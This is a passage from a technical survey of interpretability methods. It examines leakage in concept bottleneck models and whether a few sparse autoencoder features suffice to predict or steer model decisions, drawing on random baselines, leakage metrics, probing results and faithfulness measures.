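| CUB | trained on CUB | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

The researchers conclude that comparing models at NEC = 5 controls leakage. The CLIP results mostly support this. On ImageNet, random concepts reached 18.04% accuracy, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but about 35 percentage points below LF-CBM. Their accuracy rose to 39.63% when the researchers allowed more concepts and averaged the results over six NEC levels from 5 to 30.

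The last row does not support their conclusion. On CUB, with a backbone trained to recognise the same 200 species, random concepts reached 68.91%, which is 15 points above LF-CBM and 90% of the standard network's accuracy. M-CBM reached 72.54% at NEC = 5 with a very similar backbone, less than four points higher than random concepts.

The backbone seems to account for most of this. Both CUB rows use 512 random concepts, but accuracy was 44 points higher with the backbone trained on birds. This is probably because that training had already grouped each species' photographs into a tight cluster, and well-separated clusters tend to remain distinguishable along random directions. The classifier can then identify each species from the few directions on which it happens to stand out. High accuracy with five named concepts per class is therefore much stronger evidence for the concepts when the backbone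 is general than when it was trained for the task.

The random baseline also beat LM4CV, a method whose concepts have real names, in every test. LM4CV uses a dense final layer, so to reach NEC = 5 it has to reduce its whole vocabulary to five concepts. It classified 3.77% of ImageNet images correctly. A low score at a fixed NEC can therefore result from too small a vocabulary as well as from poor concepts.

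### Random words as concept names

Random directions have no names, so they don't show whether a named bottleneck's accuracy depends on its names. De Santis and colleagues tested this on CUB by replacing every concept name with a random English word. They put "bird" in front of each word (for example, "bird pizza") to make the annotating model more likely to mark some of them as present. Then they trained each bottleneck as usual, with the same number of concepts as before.

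With VLG-CBM's original annotation procedure, random words and real concepts both reached nearly the black box's accuracy at about NCC = 1.5. The object detector searches for a concept only in photographs of its assigned classes, so if "bird pizza" is assigned only to the chipping sparrow, no photograph of another species can be labelled with it. A concept layer trained on these labels learns to recognise chipping sparrows. One or two such concepts are enough to identify a species, so sparsity can't prevent this leakage.

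In De Santis and colleagues' variant, which searches every photograph for every concept, accuracy fell substantially with both real and random concept names, and it again depended on sparsity. Real names gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones when the explanations were short. Accuracy with random names was still well above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species, presumably because the detector's responses to a meaningless phrase still depend on what the bird looks like.

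M-CBM benefited more clearly from real concepts, but only at NCC values of about 3 to 5. At values of 10 or more, which include five of the six NCC levels in its average accuracy, its random-word version was about as accurate. That average is therefore weak evidence that its concepts help on CUB.

### Measuring leakage

Random controls show how well a bottleneck can do without meaningful concepts, but not how much a particular trained model leaks. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines two leakage scores based on entropy and mutual information. The entropy H(y) measures how uncertain the label y is, and the mutual information I(a; y) measures how much knowing a reduces that uncertainty.

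Concepts-task leakage compares how much a concept's predicted value ĉ and its true value c reveal about the label:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

For an equal mix of cats and dogs, H(y) is 1 bit. The true value of "fur" is always 1, so it provides 0 bits of information about y. The predicted value is enough to tell cats from dogs, so it provides 1 bit. CTL is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum.

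Interconcept leakage measures whether predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true ones do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

If webbed feet and flat bills always occur together in the data, the second fraction is already 1, so ICL is zero for that pair however much the model mixes them up.

Parisini and colleagues checked the CTL and ICL scores against the effect of corrections on six synthetic datasets. They gave each model's final layer the true concepts and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a final layer trained on the true concepts. A large shortfall suggests that the model's final layer relied on leaked information. The shortfall's correlation with CTL ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, and with ICL from 0.48 to 0.86. Both scores were close to zero for models trained independently with hard concepts.

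In one pair of models, concept accuracy did not reveal leakage. Both models predicted the concepts and the label with 100% accuracy, to three decimal places, but one was trained with a much smaller weight on concept errors. When the final layers received the true concepts instead of the predicted ones, label accuracy stayed the same in one model and fell by 67 percentage points in the other.

Leakage was greater in eight of nine comparisons when the researchers removed about a third of the concepts, so that the rest no longer determined the label. It was also greater in seven of nine when a linear final layer had to learn a nonlinear rule. This matters for tests of small concept sets because, when needed concepts are left out, joint training can reward a model for encoding the missing information in the remaining ones. In an example from Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was positive if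 at least two of three independent concepts were present. The true values of two concepts gave an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking), but a model trained jointly with only those two reached 0.999.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage across all the concepts together as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the predicted concept values ĉ add about the label y once the true values c are known. They estimate it by training one classifier on c and another on both c and ĉ, then subtracting the second's average log loss from the first's. For cats and dogs, the first loss would be 1 bit and the second would be zero.

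For a single concept, this quantity is never smaller than the unscaled difference in the CTL formula. CTL can miss leakage when a concept is poorly predicted, because the information lost about the real concept offsets the extra information about the label. The drawback of Makonnen and colleagues' measure is that it depends on the classifiers used to estimate it. Their estimates generally fell as they reduced the leakage in synthetic data, but a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

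Some tests measure accuracy instead of information. Srivastava and colleagues describe one that removes the concepts with the largest contributions and records how quickly accuracy drops. They point out that the result depends on sparsity, since accuracy can't fall further once all the contributing concepts are gone.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, use a simpler test that replaces each concept value with the model's yes-or-no prediction, so the final layer receives 1 instead of 0.8. The prediction itself doesn't change, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the final layer used other information in the original values. They applied the test to pictures of invented robots whose body parts determined which of two types they belonged to.

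The table gives the accuracy of a standard bottleneck before and after the researchers corrected its uncertain concepts with true values, for five ways of choosing concepts. For the last three, the standard bottleneck was an LF-CBM.

| Concepts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those an annotator would list | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotator's list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
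| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

On the three automated sets, using the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no, reduced accuracy by about as much as using the true values. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models relied on leakage. Rounding could also explain part of the drop, because it removes legitimate uncertainty about a concept and gives the final layer unusual inputs. But with the concepts from the true rule and the annotator's list, all the architectures they tested gained more from the true values than from their own answers, so yes-or-no inputs were not the only problem.

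CTL and I(y; ĉ | c) both treat the annotations as the concept's true meaning, so they can't detect problems in the annotations. If an annotator marks "bird pizza" only in photographs of chipping sparrows, the annotation already reveals the species. A model that predicts this annotation perfectly has a leakage score of zero, although the name contributes nothing to its accuracy. Replacing the names with random words reveals the problem.

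### Remedies and their costs

Hard concepts remove the small differences that separated the cats from the dogs. In Havasi and colleagues' version, the model draws many random yes-or-no lists from the concept probabilities and averages the label predictions for them. An uncertain concept is therefore present in some lists and absent in others, but the label predictor never receives the probability itself.

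Predicting the concepts independently can produce impossible combinations, such as fur and scales on the same animal. To avoid this, Havasi and colleagues also built an autoregressive version, which predicts the concepts one at a time and uses each prediction to make the next. The table shows their results on CUB; λ is the weight on concept errors in training.

| Model | All 112 concepts correct | Label correct |
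|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never got every concept right, but its label accuracy was among the highest. The autoregressive hard model's label accuracy was within a point of the best soft model's. The autoregressive model also became more accurate when the researchers supplied true concepts, while the joint soft models became less accurate.

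This comparison may favor the hard models, which used a two-layer network to predict the label, while the soft models used a linear layer. Also, all photographs of a species share the same annotations, so an autoregressive model could identify the species after predicting a few concepts and then fill in the rest from the annotations it learned for that species. That would explain why it predicted all the concepts correctly almost exactly as often as it predicted the label correctly.

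The autoregressive model also takes longer to train. Based on the reported times and numbers of training rounds, it took about 4.6 hours on CUB, compared with about 53 minutes for the soft models.

When the concept list is incomplete, a model with hard concepts loses accuracy that one with soft concepts could recover through leakage. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no values, which restores the accuracy, but the named concepts no longer explain the whole decision. A user can average out the side channel, which returns accuracy to the level the named concepts support. Adding unnamed values to a soft model doesn't have the same benefit. Mahinpei and colleagues gave their two-concept model a spare value for the missing third concept, but it didn't reliably capture that concept, and the two named values still carried information about it.

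Restricting concepts to hard yes-or-no values doesn't make their names meaningful either. Mahinpei and colleagues created random concepts for images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 by giving each pixel a random positive weight and checking whether the weighted sum fell below a random threshold. They used these concepts to predict whether each digit was even.

| Random concepts | True yes-or-no values | Predicted soft values |
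|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% |
| 2 | 65.31% | 71.57% |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% |
| 50 | 78.18% | 89.68% |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% |

Soft values were better throughout, and their advantage grew from about 3 points to 14. Hard values still reached 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is consistent with Parisini and colleagues' claim that hard bottlenecks have no leakage by definition, because their definition compares predicted values with true ones, and here the true values of meaningless concepts were useful.

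Information-bottleneck training keeps soft values but penalises differences in those values between inputs that share a concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary training requires each value to contain its concept but does not keep other information out. They add a penalty on I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information the value zⱼ contains about the input x beyond the concept cⱼ. For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls the value towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

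The noise hides small differences in concept values, but many small differences together can still reveal the label. Suppose a cat's values for fur and tail are 3.1 and 2.9 before the noise, and a dog's are 2.9 and 3.1. Comparing the two noisy values identifies the animal only about 56% of the time. With 112 concepts that each differ from 3 by 0.1, up or down depending on the animal, the best combination would be right about 86% of the time. A stronger penalty shrinks these differences further, but then the model can't use information that its concepts lack. The method also needs concept annotations, and it would enforce a random concept like "bird pizza" just as it would "webbed feet".

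Sparsity is the easiest remedy to apply because it changes only the final layer, and it makes explanations shorter. Its main drawback is lower accuracy, especially for methods with weak concepts. It also doesn't reliably prevent leakage: random directions reached 68.91% on CUB, and random words needed only one or two concepts per species. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that controlling NCC doesn't eliminate leakage. They suggest that extra bottleneck layers might help but did not test this.

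### Useful concepts without good names

A concept can be useful even if nobody has a good name for it. De Santis and colleagues argue that models sometimes match or exceed human experts, so limiting them to concepts people already know could discard something worth learning. They cite a study in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. The grandmasters were able to learn them, which is evidence that the concepts had content.

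Leakage can also help researchers find missing concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that when soft values predict the label much better than hard ones, the concepts may be irrelevant or too coarse. Experts could then examine what the soft values encode and split a broad concept into more useful ones.

This reply supports the features a model has learned, but not the names attached to them. Sufficiency alone isn't enough to justify it, because a large enough set of random directions is also sufficient. A discovered concept needs to do better than random directions when only a few are allowed, and people need a way to recognise it, such as a set of example images.

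M-CBM gives the annotating model a name and reference images for each concept. On CUB's human-labelled concepts, adding 25 reference images raised the model's accuracy from 65.91% to 69.46%. In the random-word version, De Santis and colleagues left out the reference images to avoid revealing the original concepts. M-CBM's advantage over random words at high sparsity could therefore come from the names, the images or both. Testing random names with the original reference images would help separate their effects.

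## Predicting decisions from a few sparse autoencoder features

SAE features exist before anyone names them, so a tester can measure how well a few of them predict a model's decisions without relying on an annotator. The usual tool is a sparse probe, a simple classifier trained on only k features or neurons. If the probe predicts an output well on new inputs, those features are close to statistically sufficient for that output.

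### How a sparse probe works

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained sparse probes to answer yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Their procedure has six steps:

1. **Record.** A language model processes each training text, and the researchers save its activation vector at the last token (a word or word fragment).
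2. **Encode.** An SAE converts each vector into feature activations.
3. **Rank.** For each feature, they compare the average activation on the "yes" texts with the average on the "no" texts. The features with the largest differences rank highest.
4. **Select.** They keep the top k features.
5. **Fit.** A logistic regression learns a weight for each of the k features.
6. **Score.** They measure the AUC on texts that played no part in the earlier steps.

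The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" text higher than a random "no" text. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of answers the probe gets right. If the two classes are equally common and their scores follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to an accuracy of about 77% at the best cut-off.

The ranking step can miss the best features. Suppose feature A averages 4.0 on "yes" texts and 0.5 on "no" texts, feature B averages 9.0 and 7.0, and feature C is 0.8 on every "yes" text and 0 on every "no" text. With k = 2, the method keeps A and B, even though C alone separates the two groups perfectly. A low score therefore shows that the selected features were not enough, but a different set of k features might have been.

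Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) select features differently in *A is for Absorption*. They first fit a classifier to all the features, with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights. They then keep the k features with the largest weights and fit a new classifier to those. Because this method considers the features together, it is less likely to select two that carry the same information.

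Scoring on new texts matters because the dictionaries are so large that some features will separate the training texts by chance. If 16,384 features were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and half of 100 training texts were "yes", the top feature's averages on the "yes" and "no" texts would differ by about 0.8. Its AUC would be about 0.71 on the training texts and 0.5 on new texts.

To interpret a sparse probe's score, a tester needs to compare it with several others:

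- **The full activation vector.** A classifier trained on all the activations, called a dense probe, shows how much information about the target is available at that layer.
- **All SAE features.** If these score well below the dense probe, the SAE has lost information. If they score well above the k features, the limit of k is responsible.
- **k neurons.** These show whether the SAE concentrates the information better than the network's own units do.
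- **Random directions.** An untrained dictionary of the same size shows how much of the score comes from having so many candidates to choose from.

### Correct labels as the target

Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, with 113 datasets. The questions included whether a headline had appeared on a front page and whether one sentence followed from another. The sparse probes used 16 or 128 features from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or a million. The researchers compared them with five kinds of classifier trained on the full activation vector, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

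For each dataset, the researchers chose the method with the best AUC on validation texts and recorded its AUC on test texts. They did this once with only the dense methods and once with the sparse probes added. A sparse probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding sparse probes slightly lowered the average test AUC, evidently because the validation results overstated how well some of them worked. Adding sparse probes also didn't meaningfully improve the average when training examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some training labels were wrong.

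Better baselines also shrank an apparent advantage of sparse probes. On 60 of the datasets, sparse probes that used only the last token beat the dense probes 2.2% of the time. Taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%. When the researchers let the dense probes learn how to combine tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7%. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a study with more positive results compared its SAE classifiers with last-token baselines. They caution that the studies also differ in other ways, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

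These experiments test whether SAE features are more useful than the original activations, which is a harder standard than sufficiency. The features are computed from the activations and can't contain extra information, so a sparse probe that only matched a dense one would be strong evidence that a few features are enough. For some questions a single feature was nearly perfect, such as one that reached an AUC of 0.989 at recognising places in Italy, but scores generally rose as k, the number of features, increased.

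As with bottleneck concepts, a high score doesn't show that a feature's name is accurate. The automatic description of the Italy feature was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature had an AUC of 0.82 at telling ChatGPT text from human text, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts ended in a full stop more often, and the human texts in a space. A feature that responds to strings of numbers had an AUC of 0.78 at identifying headlines from the Obama administration.

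Label errors can make a feature look less predictive than it is. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but had an AUC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the majority more often than a 128-feature probe or a dense probe did, so label errors explain part of its low AUC.

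Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, used a larger set of named features for a harder task, predicting whether a registered clinical trial will be completed or end early from its protocol alone. An SAE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied 65,536 features. A language model named 11,082 of them, and Shen kept the 1,772 whose names allowed a second language model to identify the passages where the feature was active. Shen then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, using a yes-or-no value for each of these concepts, and 162 of them had nonzero weights.

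The probe's balanced accuracy was 64.8% on 1,000 test trials, where guessing would give 50%. Over five prediction tasks, it averaged 68.7%. A second probe, which used the named features' activations instead of yes-or-no values, averaged 73.4%, about the same as a dense probe on the same layer. The features therefore retained most of the useful information, but reducing them to yes-or-no concepts lost some of it.

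To test whether this required a trained SAE, Shen repeated the procedure with the network's neurons and with a random dictionary of the same size as the SAE. On trial completion, the SAE probe was 7.9 points more accurate than the neuron probe, but Shen reports only that it was at least as accurate as the random-dictionary probe. The naming test separated the three much more clearly, with 46% of the selected SAE features passing, against 25% of the selected neurons and 20% of the selected random directions. When the test also included passages where the feature was only weakly active, the figures were 25%, 7% and 4%.

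Knowing which concepts are present also helps little without knowing how each one relates to completion. Another language model, deepseek-v4-flash, predicted trial completion with 61.0% balanced accuracy on 250 protocols. Adding the names of the detected concepts gave 59.4%. When Shen also supplied each concept's measured association with completion in past trials and the outcomes of similar trials, balanced accuracy rose to 71.2%.

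### The model's own behaviour as the target

In the label experiments, Gemma and Llama were not asked the question, so the results don't show whether a few features can predict the model's decisions. The same is true of the results for AnyBottle's text classifiers, which were trained on labels. Testing this requires a prediction target taken from the model's behaviour.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) predicted which of two responses a language model would prefer. They collected choices from three models on 27,734 pairs of responses. A separate embedding model turned each response into a vector, and they trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on the differences between the paired vectors. A logistic regression then predicted each model's choice from those features.

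They compared this with four other ways of obtaining 32 features. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. The supervised methods first train a neural network to predict the choices, then take features from its last hidden layer. The "Interpretable" column gives the number of features whose written descriptions passed a test on new pairs, and the other columns give the AUC.

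| Source of the 32 features | Interpretable | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 32 features | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Best 32 of 128 SAE features | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised network, then SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Supervised network, then PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The 32 ordinary SAE features are far from sufficient to predict the choices. Under the normal-curve assumption above, their AUCs correspond to predicting about 58% to 61% of the choices correctly, compared with 73% to 76% for the supervised features. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the gap to nonlinear relations between the vectors and the choices. Unlike the ordinary SAE, the supervised network also received the prompt, so some of its advantage may come from that extra information. A dense linear probe on the same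 vector differences would distinguish between these explanations.

The features also come from the embedding model's representation of the text, not from the three judges' internals, so they can describe only patterns in the judges' choices. One feature distinguishes responses that fulfil a sensitive request from those that refuse it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured refusals more than human raters did.

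Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, used features from inside CLIP to predict whether it would classify an image correctly and, if not, whether the image was ordinary, corrupted or part of a deliberate attack. An SAE with 49,152 features encoded each part of the image, and they averaged each feature's activation over the parts. They kept the K largest averages, set the rest to zero and passed the result to a five-layer neural network. The table shows the network's accuracy in per cent.

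| Features kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 88.1 | 76.8 | 73.0 |
| 500 | 87.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| All 49,152 | 87.7 | 74.5 | 72.1 |

Accuracy was highest with 300 features, or 0.6% of the dictionary, but on CIFAR-10 the advantage over using the full dictionary was smaller than the variation between training runs. As in UCBM, the selected features could differ from image to image, so the dataset as a whole may require thousands of features.

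Few of these features correspond to a concept a person could name. Ma and colleagues examined the 5% of features with the highest average activations and found that about a quarter had example images with a shared class concept. They had also fine-tuned the SAE to predict failures, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.5% to 73.0% but meant that the dictionary was partly fitted to the target. The target depends on both CLIP's answer and the correct label, so even a perfect predictor would show only whether CLIP was wrong, not which answer it gave.

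### A decision concentrated in one feature

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a few features can predict a language model's behaviour. The researchers gave three models 9,261 scenarios about social customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented custom is to open it later, but the prompt states that people open gifts immediately. The researchers counted a model as resisting if its advice still followed the documented custom. Llama-3.1-8B resisted in 17.6% of scenarios, Gemma-3-12B in 16.2% and Qwen-3.5-27B in 42.9%.

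Arif and colleagues then tried to predict resistance from the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They compared the best single SAE feature with a dense probe and a classifier that used only word counts from the prompt. They ranked the scores within each country so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising countries where resistance is common.

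| AUC for resistance | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Best single feature | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Dense probe | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.91–0.92 |

For Llama and Gemma, the best single feature did slightly worse than counting words. All the active features together reached 0.72 for Llama and 0.79 for Gemma, so most of the gap between the best feature and the dense probe came from using only one feature. The rest came from information that the SAEs lost. The SAEs' reconstruction errors were larger than the variation between scenarios at almost every layer, but the features predicted resistance fairly well.

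In Qwen, a single feature captured most of what the dense probe could predict. The researchers chose features on training scenarios and tested them on others, and they got the same feature with every split of the data. This feature, at layer 34 of 64, was active for 89% of the answers in which Qwen resisted the stated custom and 37% of those in which it didn't. Predicting resistance only when the feature is active is correct about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for always predicting that Qwen will follow the custom.

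Arif and colleagues conclude that the feature tracks whether Qwen is about to depart from the custom stated in the prompt, whether or not that custom is true. This makes the feature more a sign of the decision than a reason for it. When the prompt stated a true custom, the feature was active for 65% of the answers that departed from it and only 17% of those that followed it, so the natural name "this custom is false" doesn't fit.

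The researchers also set the feature's activation to zero or to a high value while Qwen wrote 200 answers, but this had little effect on the answers.

| Change | Answers that resist |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2% |
| Feature set to zero | 46.2% |
| Feature set high | 49.5% |
| Feature set to three times that value | 49.5% |
| Random feature set high | 46.0% |

Setting the feature high raised resistance by 3.5 points compared with a random feature (95% interval 0 to 7). The changes altered the wording of at least 83% of the answers, so they did affect the output. The researchers infer that many directions carry the decision by this layer. A feature can therefore be nearly sufficient for predicting a decision while having almost no effect on it.

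### When one concept needs several features

A single feature can also score badly because the SAE has divided the concept among several features. Chanin and colleagues studied this using the first letter of a word, a concept whose correct value is easy to check. Gemma-2-2B can name the first letter when prompted, and a dense probe can identify it from the model's activations. The researchers looked for SAE features that could also identify it.

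The researchers sometimes found feature splitting, where the SAE represents one concept with several narrower features. In one SAE, "starts with L" was split between a feature for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. A probe that used only one of them missed many words, and adding the other raised its F1 score sharply. For the letter N, adding a second feature made little difference. The researchers count a split whenever another feature raises F1 by more than 0.03.

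Splitting is fairly easy to handle, since both features have clear names and a slightly larger k includes them. Feature absorption is harder to notice. One feature appeared to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive for the word "short", and a separate feature for "short" was active instead. The "short" feature was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main feature, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount.

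Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model relied on this contribution by setting the "short" feature to zero and measuring how much less the model favoured the correct letter. No other feature had nearly as large an effect on that word. When they removed the part of the feature that pointed towards "starts with S" before zeroing the feature, the effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore using the concept even though the feature named after it did not activate.

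Absorption occurs because SAE training rewards sparsity. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the activation vector for the word "short" is their sum.

- With one feature for each direction, both have activation 1, and the total activation is 2.
- With a single feature that points along the sum, the activation is √2, or about 1.41.

Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector exactly, but the second has a lower penalty on total activation. Other words beginning with S still use the general feature, so its most active examples look entirely consistent. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of hierarchy, where one concept always implies another. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

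Each absorbing feature creates exceptions for a sparse probe. Adding the "short" feature fixes only that word. If a hundred words had their own absorbing features, the probe could need a hundred extra features to recover a concept that a dense probe finds with one weighted sum. No SAE feature matched the dense probe's performance across the alphabet. A list of active features can also mislead, because "starts with S" would be missing from the explanation for "short".

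The "living room" feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found was almost sufficient on English sentences like those in the training set, with an AUC of 0.99, but clearly insufficient when they translated the sentences into French, where its AUC was 0.64. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. The SAE may have separate features for the same concept in other languages, though this experiment doesn't establish that.

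The low single-feature scores for Llama and Gemma show that the decision is spread across the SAE's dictionary, but they don't show how the model itself represents it. Arif and colleagues describe the decision as spread over many directions, but their dense probe reached 0.78 and 0.83 on these models, and it is linear, so it uses a single direction in activation space. Much of the information about resistance can therefore be found along one direction that the SAE doesn't have as a feature.

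### Random dictionaries and random models

If a few SAE features predict a target well, it is tempting to conclude that the SAE has found variables the model really uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with parts fixed at random values. They made three versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions stay random, and the SAE learns only when to activate each one.
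- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, which largely fixes when each feature is active. The SAE learns the activation thresholds and the directions.

On activations from Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features, the random versions scored 0.69 on a standard set of sparse-probing tasks and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. Scores were also close for automatically written feature descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and for edits to the model's factual knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). If guessing scores 0.5 on the probing tasks, the random versions achieved about 86% of the ordinary SAEs' improvement over guessing.

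Each of these baselines still learns from the model's activations, so they are less random than their names suggest. The soft-frozen decoder has the most freedom. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The comparison therefore shows that a probing score near 0.7 is possible without freely learned directions, but not that training contributes nothing.

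Shen found a large difference between trained and random dictionaries in how many features could be named, while Korznikov and colleagues found a small one. Shen's random dictionary had no training at all, and the two studies used different naming tests, which helps to explain the gap. In both studies, random dictionaries came close to trained ones on prediction.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If real SAEs behave similarly, a rare concept may have no feature of its own,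 and a sparse probe would have to assemble it from features that stand for other things.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. In many settings, the SAEs' reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. The researchers recommend random baselines as a routine check.

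The same concern applies to sparse probing, although those scores don't measure it. A random network's activations still depend on the words in its input, so a feature that responds to "excellent" can help predict whether a film review is positive, even though the network has no representation of sentiment. To attribute a good probing score to something the model learned, a tester should repeat the whole procedure, including the SAE training, on a copy of the model with random weights.

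Comparing features with word counts is a version of this check that takes less compute. In the study of social customs, the best single features for Llama and Gemma did not beat word counts, while Qwen's beat them by about 0.15 to 0.19, so the words of the prompt can't explain most of that feature's success. A sparse probe on a random dictionary for the same layer of Qwen would show whether finding such a feature depended on training the SAE.

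## Intervening on a few sparse autoencoder features inside the model

As the Qwen feature for resisting a stated custom showed, a feature can predict a decision while having little effect on it. To find out whether a few features are enough for the model itself, a tester changes all the others while the model runs:

1. Run the model on an input and use an SAE to turn its activations into feature values.
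2. Keep the values of the chosen features and replace the rest.
3. Decode the edited values into an activation vector, put it back into the model and let the later layers run.
4. Compare the new output with the original one.

If the chosen features come from several layers, researchers call them a circuit. The chosen features in later layers then take the values computed from the edited earlier ones.

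### Faithfulness and necessity

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, score a circuit C by

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is an average score for the behaviour, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" after a plural subject. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The necessity test applies the same formula to the circuit's complement, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. A result near 0 shows that the behaviour depends on the circuit.

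Suppose the full model scores 3.0 and the fully ablated model scores 0.5. If keeping only 40 features gives a score of 2.5, their faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. If ablating only those 40 gives 0.75, the faithfulness of the remaining features is 0.1, and the model has lost 90% of the behaviour.

The two results need not add up to 1. If a model holds two copies of the same information, each copy can have a faithfulness of 1, and if the answer depends on two pieces of information together, each piece alone can have a faithfulness of 0. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some of the ablated features may have worked against the answer.

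High faithfulness doesn't guarantee that the circuit makes the same individual decisions as the model. Suppose the model scores 3.0 on each of two sentences, while the circuit scores 5.5 on the first and −0.5 on the second. The circuit's average is 2.5, so its faithfulness is again 0.8, but it gives the wrong verb for the second sentence. A tester who wants to explain decisions should therefore report agreement as well.

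### Zero, mean and counterfactual replacement

The measured effect of a feature depends on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose a plural-noun feature's activation is 4 on the current sentence, 3 on average over the dataset, and 1 on the matching singular sentence. If each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the score, setting the feature to zero lowers the score by 2.0, using the average lowers it by 0.5, and using the value from the singular sentence lowers it by 1.5.

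Zero is a natural value for an SAE feature, since most features are inactive on most inputs. But setting a feature to zero also removes anything it contributes equally to every input, which later layers may rely on.

Replacing each feature with its average keeps that constant part. Marks and colleagues average over the task's own sentences, separately for each position, so the fully ablated model still has information about the task but not about the particular input. However, averages are rarely zero. A feature with an activation of 5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.05, so ablating thousands of such features turns them all on slightly, a pattern that no real input produces.

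Counterfactual replacement takes the values from a second input, such as the singular sentence. Each replacement value is one the model actually produces, though the mixture of values from two sentences may be unusual. The test covers only features whose values differ between the two inputs. A feature that leads the model to predict a verb would have the same value in both sentences, so a circuit could pass the test without including it.

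### Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error

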